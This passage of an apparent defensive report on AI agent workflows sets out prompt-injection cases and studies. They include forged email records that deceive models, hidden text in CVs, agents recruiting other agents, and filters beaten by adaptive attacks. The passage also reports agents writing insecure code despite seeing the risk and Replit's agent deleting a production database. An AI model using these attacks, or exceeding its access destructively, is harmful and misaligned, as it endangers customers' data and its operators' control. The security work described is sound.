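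UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Five days later, Microsoft closed the case because the behaviour was "by design". Its documentation did warn that the feeds could be public, but several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed their apps' security and still missed the problem. Customers also couldn't see the access logs, so Indiana had to get them from Microsoft to confirm that only UpGuard had downloaded its data.

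Microsoft then made data private by default, in an update that SiliconANGLE's *Misconfigured Microsoft Power Apps applications found to expose 38M records* (2021) dates to early August. Zenity tested the change and found that the feed stayed closed even when the testers managed to switch table permissions off. This also protected existing portals whose builders did not know about the problem, although it broke some programs that relied on open feeds.

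The documentation and the reviews depended on someone noticing the risk in each portal, while Microsoft's change worked even if nobody did. This is only one case, but it is strong evidence that a default can protect people a warning doesn't reach.

After the change, builders could still make data public in another way. On Power Pages, the successor to these portals, they can give anonymous visitors permission to read a table, a method Zenity had suggested in 2021 for data that really had to be public. *1.1 Million UK NHS Employee Records Exposed From Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a company serving Britain's National Health Service had exposed employees' details, including home addresses, through insecure permissions. According to CyberScoop, AppOmni, which found the exposure, said people easily make errors when setting access controls.

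Criminals now exploit the same mistake. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes in its *Cybersecurity Alert* a group called ExfilSquad that emerged in mid-2026. The group copies data that anonymous visitors can read on Power Pages sites, apparently without needing a software flaw, and threatens to publish it unless the owner pays. More than 10,000 sites are potentially vulnerable. Safe defaults don't protect builders who change a setting without understanding the result.

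### Training or safer tools

OWASP recommends both training and safer defaults. Half of its ten entries call for educating builders, and it argues that platforms cannot solve the problem of hostile input "on their own". Microsoft also considers guidance for builders vital, even with its built-in protections, because an agent depends on the instructions its builder writes.

Two papers from May 2026 put more responsibility on those who design the tools. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, argue that securing agents now requires more expertise than typical developers or users have. They want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as an isolated environment that a developer can add with a simple call. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that all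 21 agent products they examined rely on people to approve actions, set limits or write rules. They want people to keep this role because only users know what they intend, but they object that current designs ask too much, such as writing rules in a formal language. Instead, a person could write a rule in ordinary words, and software could translate it into a form the system enforces.

The two proposals are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A platform could ensure that the support mailbox sends a customer's record only to that customer, and the employee wouldn't need to know how. But only someone who knows the business can say whether a customer's accountant may receive it too.

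Neither paper tested its proposal on users. In the closest experiment, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities in their sample, restored each project to its earlier state and had an AI agent do the same task again. They changed one condition at a time and ran each version 210 times.

| Condition | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| Short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write | 25.7% |
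| Same prompt, with security guidance added to the tool | 11.9% |
| Same prompt, plus a request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same prompt, plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Same prompt, with a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Guidance in the tool worked about as well as the best change to the prompt, and a supplier could provide it to everyone. The detailed prompt probably did worse because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement about security. Teaching builders one useful phrase might therefore help more than teaching them a little technical vocabulary, which could backfire. In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability returned, the agent recognised the risk but produced insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. This is a reason for tools to block a release until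 someone resolves the risk.

The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so no builders took part. Kahn and Hastings cite a study by Feldman and Anderson in which people with even minimal computer science training got better code from AI models than people with none, but better code there doesn't mean more secure code. Wang and colleagues point to browser security warnings, which most people ignored until designers simplified them, showed fewer and made the safe choice automatic. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which trained and untrained builders make the same workflow on platforms with strict and loose defaults, which would settle whether training or design matters more.

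Specialists make these mistakes too, which limits how much training can be expected to help. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two commercial agent products. Professional teams had developed both under stricter review than open-source projects usually get, yet the researchers could run their own programs on the servers behind each product. Two products are too few to show how common such mistakes are among specialists.

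One of the products, a platform for building agents, had few restrictions because its developers assumed that users would add safeguards before deploying an agent. A builder who assumes the platform is secure would leave those safeguards out.

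## Technical controls and what each one stops

An email to the support mailbox passes several points where a control could stop an attack, from the trigger that admits it to the log that records the reply. Some controls rely on a model to detect hostile text, while others, such as database permissions, work even when an attacker has fooled the model. Fendley and colleagues consider controls enforced outside the model stronger, though their attacks also got past many such controls that covered only part of the attack's route.

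### Limits on who can start a workflow

The help-desk agent's builder had turned off the login requirement, which would have kept strangers out. A list of permitted users would have stopped Owen from reading the customer database through Ruth's agent. Fendley and colleagues recommend that an authorised person approve the run before an agent with sensitive access reads text supplied by outsiders.

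These checks fail if the platform misidentifies the requester, as in BodySnatcher, or if the person approving the run can't see the hostile part of the message. They are hardly usable for a customer mailbox, because it exists to receive mail from strangers. The company can still limit how many runs one sender may start in a day, which slows repeated attempts.

### Filters for prompt injection

A filter is usually a small model trained on examples of prompt injection. Microsoft apparently used one to stop Zenity's original emails.

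The earlier calculation for repeated emails applies to filters too. If a filter catches 99% of hostile emails and the agent obeys every one that gets through, an attacker has a 63% chance of success with 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance with 300. To keep the risk from 100 emails to 1%, the filter would have to catch 99.99% of hostile emails.

Real attempts aren't independent, since copies of one email tend to fail together and attackers learn from the ones that work. The company may also block the sender after a few attempts. If the agent obeys only one in ten of the emails the filter misses, the risk from 100 emails falls to about 10%.

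In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much attackers gain by adapting. They gave a language model six rounds to rewrite each attack, telling it only how often its attempts had succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% for standard attacks to 33.4% for adapted ones. With the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. A low rate can also reflect the model more than the filter, since standard attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence.

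Filters also block legitimate work. With PIGuard or a similar product, ProtectAI, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model, because the filters removed harmless content that the agents needed.

Filters are less effective when the user's instructions are vague. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard in 54.2% of cases when the request left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. The 54.2% figure is rough because it comes from only 24 test cases. A request like "deal with this customer's email" leaves the choice of action to the email, so an attacker can write one that looks like an ordinary task.

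Newer models resist planted commands much better than planted facts. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and 0.2% of 935 attacks containing instructions succeeded. The researchers then tried 108 attacks that forged data instead, and 49.1% succeeded. For example, text in the body of an email imitated the layout of the mail system's own records, so the model read a false sender. The filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 forgeries, because they contained no command for it to recognise.

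### Narrow tools and credentials

Write access limited to a few fields would have stopped Tenable from getting a free trip, and a credential that reads one customer's record at a time would have prevented the bulk theft in Zenity's test. Narrow access works even if nobody notices the attack, but it can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs.

Some systems set new limits for each task. Progent derives a policy from the user's request that restricts which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. In the GPT-5.2 tests, it reduced successful forgeries from 49.1% to 22.2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 81.4%.

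Task completion fell much more when tasks were open-ended. Ma and colleagues ran Progent with GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark of such tasks, and completion fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. On many vague requests, Progent allowed only tools that read data, so the agent couldn't finish the work. A mailbox workflow does the same job every day, so someone who knows the job can set its limits once and avoid this problem.

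### Connector policies

A connector policy blocks careless designs before anyone attacks them, and it applies to every builder, including those who don't know about prompt injection.

A policy that restricts which connectors can be used together would not have stopped ShareLeak, in which the agent read SharePoint lists and sent the data through Outlook. Most companies that use Microsoft's products would allow that combination. Builders could also bypass the policy by accident if one workflow copies records to a shared file and another emails the file. BeyondTrust's Simon Maxwell-Stewart told TechNadu that these policies are frequently absent in Copilot Studio, so any agent can combine any connectors.

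### Isolation of code and nodes

In version 2.0, n8n turned on task runners, which run Code nodes in a separate environment with limited access. It also disabled nodes that can run arbitrary commands and blocked Code nodes from reading environment variables, the server settings where companies often keep passwords.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68668* recommends the task runner's Python sandbox as a workaround for N8scape. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71380* (2026) rates the Execute Command node 8.8 for severity because anyone with an account could use it to run commands on the server. Disabling the node removes that route.

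Isolation can be flawed. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026), a user with permission to edit workflows could bypass the check on Python code and reach the internals of the program that ran it. If the server's owner had allowed access to environment variables, the user could read those too. Task runners also don't isolate a malicious community node, which runs with n8n's own access.

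Owners can also undo a safe default. In the forum thread *Execute Command Node has removed*, a user whose automations had stopped working asked n8n to bring the node back for tasks such as processing video, which n8n's other nodes couldn't do. Another user explained how to re-enable it. A company with the same need could run those workflows on a separate server that holds no customer credentials.

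### Limits on outgoing channels

A company can restrict which web addresses, mail recipients and services a workflow may contact. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses left other routes open, as PipeLeak and SalesBleed showed. A limit on recipients would have stopped PipeLeak.

Fendley and colleagues saw the same weakness in other restrictions. A list of forbidden commands may leave out an equivalent one, and an environment that isolates files may still have an open network connection. It is therefore safer to block all outgoing traffic except to the few destinations the workflow needs. Even this fails for the support agent, because the attacker may be a customer the agent is supposed to write to.

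### Approval gates

An approval gate would probably have stopped Tenable's free trip, since few employees would accept a price change from $1,000 to $0. Approval gates work best for rare actions where the right answer is obvious. The gate failed in BodySnatcher because the impostor could approve the agent's actions.

Human approval can also fail when the right person reviews the request. In the data-forgery study, three coding agents asked the user before adding a stranger's code to a project. The model that wrote the on-screen explanation had read a forged record of an earlier check, so the malicious code looked safe. The researchers also tested a tool that compares an agent's actions with the user's request and refers doubtful cases to a person. It approved 94 of the 108 forgeries and referred 14, but it gave the correct reason for only one, so a reviewer would have looked for the wrong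 problem in the other 13.

The gate should therefore show facts taken directly from the source system, such as the recipient, the customer's name, and the old and new values. The model's explanation can appear beside them but shouldn't be the only thing the reviewer sees.

### Logs and an off switch

A log can reveal an attack in progress, though it can't prevent one by itself. For each run, the support workflow should log which customer's record it fetched and who received the reply. Software can then flag any reply that went to someone other than that customer. The log needs to be on a separate system because an intruder can disable a server's own logging, as one did on VulnCheck's Langflow decoy.

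Microsoft's security product Defender automatically lists a company's Copilot Studio agents, monitors their audit logs, and can block a suspicious action while the agent is running. Like a filter, it can't block a harmful action that it fails to detect.

The off switch has to turn off the workflow, which stops new runs, and revoke its connections, which makes any stolen tokens useless. The people who answer the mailbox should know how to do both without waiting for the builder.

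### Designs that separate instructions from data

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, doesn't try to recognise hostile text. It prevents the model that plans the work from reading any. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works, which for the support mailbox would look like this:

1. A planning model reads only the builder's instruction. It writes a short program: look up the sender's address, draft an answer, send it to that address.
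2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the customer's email and returns the values the program asks for, such as the text of the draft.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

A prompt injection in the email can spoil the draft, but it can't add a lookup of customer B, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a fixed program doesn't protect the data passing through it. If the program takes the recipient's address from the text of the email, the attacker can still choose the recipient. The tags and the policy are meant to prevent this.

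The protection is strong, but agents complete fewer tasks.

| Defence and test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with strict tracking, forged data, GPT-5.2 | 0%, against 49.1% undefended | 36.5%, against 86.5% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately, average of five models | 0.2%, against 12.9% | 21.6 points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL, same models | 0.0%, against 12.9% | 24.8 points fewer |
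| SPA with flow rules | 0% | 29.0%, against 53.0% without the rules |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the designs, but they do suggest why performance drops. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* used CaMeL without any data policies, and the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost only 13.4 points on a set of multi-step professional tasks. The strict version, which lost 50 points, also tracked how untrusted data influenced each action. Without that tracking or any policy, 25.0% of the forgeries still succeeded because they fooled the model that reads the data. *SPA*, which checks the whole program against flow rules before any tool runs, completed fewer tasks mainly because legitimate work, such as paying an emailed invoice, often requires an action to depend on outside data.

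The averages also combine very different results across models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that, without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may resist only the attacks in this benchmark, since attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in other large tests.

Protecting each agent separately leaves a gap when agents work together. One agent can correctly treat a database entry as untrusted but include it in a message to a second agent, which reads the message as its instructions. Every attack that still succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent individually worked this way. Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The same separation could have blocked the ServiceNow attack in which an agent that read tickets recruited another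 that edited records.

Researchers have found several ways to let agents do more work under these controls. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports a design that completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for an earlier version of CaMeL. Gregory and colleagues found in simulations that giving all the sensitive tools to particular agents left the others freer to work. Adding more agents also helped, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

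ROPE, another 2026 design, accepts a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it can trace that detail to the user. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, it reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points on standard tasks. On the open-ended tasks where Progent nearly stopped GPT-4o-mini from working, completion fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, and 2.9% of adapted attacks succeeded. Several of the researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. For the support mailbox, where no user types in a recipient, the company would have to declare the addresses in its customer database trustworthy.

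### Scanners

A scanner looks for flaws before a workflow or platform goes live. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes one that reads an agent's Python code and configuration files without running them. It looks for passwords left in files, tools with too much access, and places where outside text can reach a dangerous operation. On 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. The researchers built the samples themselves and included configuration flaws that general scanners weren't designed to find.

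*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further by trying to trigger each suspected flaw. Its scanner maps how an agent's parts connect, looks for a path from outside text to a dangerous operation, and then attacks a test copy over several turns of conversation. It confirmed 44 flaws in five widely used coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent. One was in Aider, which asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web address but does not check whether the address leads to an internal service.

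AgentLens confirmed 11 flaws in Langflow, while an earlier tool called AgentFuzz confirmed 3 and Agent Audit confirmed none. Some of Agent Audit's warnings there were about dummy keys in test files. Agent Audit scored 40 out of 42 on another test, which shows that a scanner's score depends heavily on the test and on whether a flaw has to work in practice to count. AgentLens also misses some flaws. It found 15 of 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw, with no false alarms.

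Both scanners need an agent's code or configuration files, so they are more useful to suppliers and IT departments than to someone arranging nodes on a screen. Fendley and colleagues' tool can read n8n workflows directly. Its first stage, which checks whether an outsider's text can reach an agent, took 52 seconds on average. A platform could run a check like this whenever a builder clicks "publish".

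### Which controls are on by default

A control that an administrator has to enable protects only companies whose administrator knows about it.

| Control | Default setting |
|---|---|
| n8n 2.0: isolated Code nodes, command-running nodes disabled | On, but the server's owner can change it |
| Langflow 1.13.0: no automatic login | On |
| Copilot Studio: login for an agent's users | On, but the builder can turn it off |
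| Copilot Studio: block on agents that use the builder's credentials | Off |
| Copilot Studio: connector policies and managed environments | An administrator must set them up |
| Copilot Studio: monitoring and real-time blocking through Defender | An administrator must set them up |
| Agentforce: confirmation before an agent sends email | Reportedly on since the PipeLeak disclosure |

n8n's upgrade notes explain how owners could test the isolated Code nodes before moving to version 2.0. Servers still on version 1 don't have the new defaults unless someone enabled them by hand.

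Maxwell-Stewart calls the missing controls in Copilot Studio the product's "out-of-the-box posture" and adds that companies don't consistently turn on auditing of the underlying data. He works for a security company, but Microsoft's own instructions also show that Defender's monitoring and blocking need to be set up. A small company that lets its support team build agents may have nobody to do this.

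### The support mailbox, rebuilt

The rebuilt workflow still uses a model to interpret the email, but the model no longer sets the search term, the recipient or the wording of the reply.

1. The trigger takes the sender's address from the mail system's own field, never from the text of the message.
2. A fixed node looks up that exact address through a service account. The account can read the customer's name, email address, order status and delivery date, and can't change anything. If there is no match, or more than one, the email goes to a member of staff.
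3. A model with no tools and no memory of earlier emails reads the message and returns one label: delivery, returns, opening hours or other. An If node sends the email to staff if the answer is "other" or isn't on the list.
4. A fixed node picks the prewritten reply for that label, fills in details from the record, and sends it as plain text to the address stored in the record. It doesn't quote the customer's email.
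5. Staff handle every refund, payment and change of address.
6. The log records the customer number, the label and the recipient. If the workflow sends far more replies than usual in an hour, it stops and alerts the team.

If customer A's email contains an instruction to look up customer B, the model may follow it, but it can only return a label, and the lookup has already happened. The reply contains only A's details and goes only to A. As in the acknowledgement workflow, a stranger who forges A's address receives nothing. The attacker can still affect which prewritten reply the company sends, so a daily limit per customer is sensible.

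The model's job here is similar to one that Tang and colleagues describe in a support workflow, where a model summarises each message, identifies what the customer wants and estimates the urgency. It doesn't need access to the database to do this.

Letting the model write the reply would be friendlier but riskier, even with the recipient fixed. An attacker could forge A's address and get the model to write that A must log in at a certain website. The company would then send A the attacker's message under its own name. If the company wants individual replies, the model can draft them for an employee to check and send.

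Someone who has broken into A's email account can still ask about A's orders. A flaw in the platform could also expose the workflow's connections, including the one to the mailbox and all its past correspondence. The service account limits what a thief could take from the database, especially if the database answers only requests for one exact address, but the company still has to install updates and be ready to replace the credentials.

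The workflow also does less than the agent did. It can't help a customer who writes from a new address, find an order by its number, or answer an accountant who writes on a client's behalf. A customer who asks two questions in one email may get an answer to only one. Staff have to handle these cases, and the number will vary by company. The support team can estimate it in advance by running last month's emails through the first three steps, with sending turned off, and counting how many would have gone to a person.

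## Joining security work with ethical safeguards

The rebuilt support mailbox reads only four fields of a customer's record, which limits what a thief could take. A privacy officer might have asked for the same limit because answering a question about a delivery requires nothing more. But a workflow can keep every attacker out and still treat people badly, for example by turning them down without giving a reason or letting them object.

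Five ethical safeguards address most problems of this kind:

- Purpose limitation: the company uses people's data only for the purpose for which it collected the data.
- Disclosure: people know when a machine is involved in dealing with them.
- Fair treatment: characteristics that have nothing to do with the decision, such as ethnic origin, don't affect the result.
- Meaningful human oversight: a person has the time, information and authority to change the result.
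- Contestability: someone who disagrees with a decision can have a person reconsider it.

### Where the two aims agree and conflict

Some measures serve both security and ethics. Deleting old records leaves less to steal and prevents uses that the people in those records never expected. A list of all the company's workflows helps the security team find forgotten connections and helps the company tell customers where their data went.

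Deciding how much to log is harder. A full log helps investigators after a theft, and its record of the model's inputs and outputs helps people contest decisions, but it is also another copy of their data. For the support mailbox, a customer number, a label and a recipient can be enough. A company that rejects a job applicant may need a fuller log to reconstruct the whole decision later. It can store that log separately, let only a few people read it, and delete it once the complaint period and any legally required retention period have passed.

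Security teams also prefer to keep their defences secret, while people who have been refused something want an explanation. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge a wrong decision if they don't know why a company made it. These demands usually don't conflict, because telling applicants which requirements the company thought they didn't meet doesn't reveal what a security filter looks for. They do conflict if the filter itself caused the rejection, which a company can avoid by having a person look at every application the filter flags.

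Tight restrictions can lead staff to use tools that nobody oversees. A recruiter whose company blocks every AI node may paste CVs into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no record of the activity and no way to stop it. Restrictions are safer when the company also offers an approved way to do the job.

Collecting less data can make a workflow less fair. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a test in which cutting CVs down to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2%, because the models relied more on the name. A hiring workflow that limits the data it uses should therefore remove names before it removes work history.

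Testing for bias can require sensitive data, since a company can't directly compare results across ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets more companies use such data to detect and correct bias. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the conditions, which are largely security controls. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias. The restriction on sharing could prevent a company from sending the data to a model on an outside supplier's servers, though the text doesn't mention that case.

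### A recruiter's workflow, reviewed twice

Suppose a recruiter expects 300 applications for a job. She builds a workflow in which a model reads each CV, compares it with the advertisement and gives it a score out of 100. After the deadline, the workflow puts the top 20 applicants in her spreadsheet and emails a rejection to the other 280, whose CVs she never sees.

The security team treats each CV as untrusted text. A CV can contain text that a person can't see but the model reads, such as white letters on a white page. In a test, the team moves a weak CV into the top 20 this way. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tests AI recommenders against planted instructions of this kind, and against ordinary-looking claims about deadlines and rival job offers. The team proposes a filter that rejects any CV with hidden text. Once the recruiter has added the filter, the team approves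 the workflow.

This review doesn't cover whether honest applicants get fair scores or what they can do about a wrong one. The filter may add to the harm, because a design template can leave invisible text in an honest applicant's CV, and that applicant would now receive a rejection without knowing why.

A separate ethics review compares CVs that are identical except for the name and finds that some names get lower scores. It also finds that rejected applicants cannot appeal. The reviewers propose hiding names and opening a mailbox for appeals. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports worrying patterns of similar bias in the first large study of hiring algorithms in real use.

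A fairness test that uses only honest CVs misses the hidden text that applicants use to cheat their way into the top 20. Each one who succeeds pushes out an honest applicant, which is also unfair treatment. The appeals mailbox could become another way in for attackers if the recruiter later has an agent answer it. A test that changes only the names on CVs also misses other kinds of bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred CVs they had written themselves to those written by people, even when the content was of equal quality. The paper's measure of this preference ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. An applicant who happens to use the employer's model could therefore have an advantage.

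A joint review would ask its questions in this order:

1. What is the decision, who is accountable for it, and does it need a model? If the job requires a particular licence, a question on the form may sort most applicants.
2. What data does the decision need? The workflow can remove names, photographs and dates of birth before the model reads anything.
3. Who can put text in front of the model, and what can that text change? Here, any applicant can change their own rank and so affect everyone else's.
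4. What makes a score go up or down? It should respond to qualifications and not to names, writing style or hidden text.
5. What happens to someone the workflow wrongly rejects? The person who handles an appeal should read the original CV, because a summary by the model may repeat the error.
6. What does the company record, and which changes require a new review? A new model should be one of them.

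The order saves work because dropping the model at the first step makes most of the later tests unnecessary. The fairness test follows the check for hostile text because changing how the workflow reads CVs can alter the scores, and earlier fairness results would no longer apply.

Both teams can use one set of test CVs to answer the fourth question. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests an AI screener on 210 CVs with controlled differences in qualifications, across 14 job descriptions. A company could build a smaller set, then add copies with only the name changed, copies reworded by a model, and copies containing hidden text.

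In this case, the review would probably stop the model from ranking anyone. The workflow would strip each CV down to the text a person can see. The model would then list the advertised requirements the applicant seems to meet, with the passage that supports each. The recruiter would decide, and the workflow would save rejections as drafts that give the main reason, mention the use of AI and name a person to contact. At two minutes per CV, the recruiter would need ten hours for 300 applications, so the safeguards would take up much of the time she had hoped to save.

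### Whether human approval catches errors

The new design depends on the recruiter noticing when the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined prompt people to approve actions as the agent works, although few public n8n templates do. Recent experiments suggest that people who review actions this way catch some errors but miss many.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent, and showed each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set, often in a way the request itself didn't reveal. In one example, a user allows an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the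 file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to see that the request breaks the limit.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
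| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain, because the range of plausible effects includes zero. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, where attacks are rare and reviewers have less reason to expect them.

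In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software, which makes them more like typical builders. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. In a second group, a model checked the actions first and referred all seven to the participant, who still approved 46.1% of them.

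A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the third group. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since few people would object to an agent phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

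Approval can also become routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from agent users and found that 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. An administrator who sees that a reviewer approves everything shouldn't conclude that the approval gate is unnecessary.

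In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025), participants chose equally qualified white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. HR Dive reports that when the AI was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% among participants who first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations.

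Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from this work that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

By contrast, Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied real recruitment for 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Lists that recruiters made by searching on their own were fairer to both sexes than the AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. Recruiters chose when to use the AI, so the jobs in each group may have differed. The system also hid names and photographs, and one of the researchers works for Jobindex.

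The task may explain part of the difference. The Danish recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and searched independently, whereas the participants in the experiments mostly had to accept or reject a recommendation. If so, the recruiter in the example should judge a sample of CVs before she sees the model's list. Her company could also add a few test CVs for which the model's output contains known errors and count how many of those errors she catches.

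### Who is responsible for what

No single person knows enough to cover both kinds of review.

| Who | For security | For the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Lists the data, accounts and outside text the workflow uses, and reports changes | States the purpose and what happens when the workflow is wrong |
| Platform administrator | Keeps the inventory, sets connector policies and can turn any workflow off | Removes old data and prevents unreviewed workflows from deciding about people |
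| Security team | Tests with hostile text, monitors and responds to attacks | Makes sure that a filter doesn't reject anyone without a human check |
| Person accountable for the decision | Accepts the remaining risk or stops the workflow | Sets the criteria, checks results for different groups and ensures that appeals get a fair hearing |
| Vendor | Fixes flaws, sets safe defaults and announces model changes | Explains what the product is suitable for and gives customers the records they need |

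In the example, the head of recruitment should be the accountable person, because the recruiter who built the workflow would be judging her own work and the IT department has no authority over hiring. If the recruiter leaves, the head of recruitment has to name a new owner or have the workflow turned off.

The 2023 text of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, describes groups such as developers, domain experts and end users, but has no separate category for an employee who builds workflows without technical training. A recruiter who builds one arguably belongs to all three groups, so a company that uses the framework has to decide which duties apply to her.

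### Review tiers

Most companies could not give every workflow a joint review. They could instead rate each workflow on four questions and use the highest rating to set its tier.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the data? | No personal data | Names, contact details, orders | Health, pay, identity documents |
| Can outsiders' text reach a model? | No | Yes, but the model has no tools and makes no important decision | Yes, and the model has tools or its answer matters |
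| Can staff undo a mistake? | Within minutes | With some effort | No, or only in part |
| What can it do to a person? | Almost nothing | Cause inconvenience | Affect their job, money or access to a service |

If every rating is low, the builder can publish after automatic checks. If the highest rating is medium, the builder answers a short questionnaire and the administrator checks the connections. Any high rating requires the joint review and the accountable person's signature. Averaging the ratings would be less safe, because a workflow that rejects job applicants could get a lower overall rating by handling only ordinary data.

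The acknowledgement workflow and the rebuilt support mailbox both fall in the middle tier. The original support agent belongs in the highest tier because strangers' text reached a model with tools. Workflows that share a file or database need to be rated together because the conditions for a leak can be spread across them.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies similar reasoning to individual actions. It sorts them by reversibility and impact, blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. The tiers proposed above have the same weakness, so a company would need to adjust them after seeing how many of its workflows fall into each.

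### Approval, limits or vendor responsibility

Companies can control builders by approving each workflow before release, by letting them build freely within enforced limits, or by relying on the vendor to make the platform safe.

Approval is the only one of these likely to catch the recruiter's mistake. Her workflow used permitted connectors and sent ordinary emails, so a technical rule would not have blocked it. However, at half a day per review, a company with 1,000 agents would need 500 working days, or more than two years of one reviewer's time. Builders also change workflows after approval, and they are more likely to use other tools when the queue is long.

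Enforced limits apply to every workflow, even when nobody is paying attention. Hossain and colleagues tested software that traces where an agent's files came from and blocks forbidden transfers. With it, one agent did something unsafe in 5.0% of test runs, down from 43.3%. But enforcing a limit doesn't show whether a rejection was deserved. Limits also tend to loosen over time, because people click "always allow" and few products later narrow the permission. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave it too much access.

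Vendors can protect customers who don't know they are at risk, as Microsoft did when it made Power Apps data private by default. Only vendors can repair a hosted platform. But a vendor doesn't know whether a builder is sorting invoices or job applicants, and it has a commercial interest in making publishing easy. Salesforce and ServiceNow both responded to reported attacks by pointing to customers' settings.

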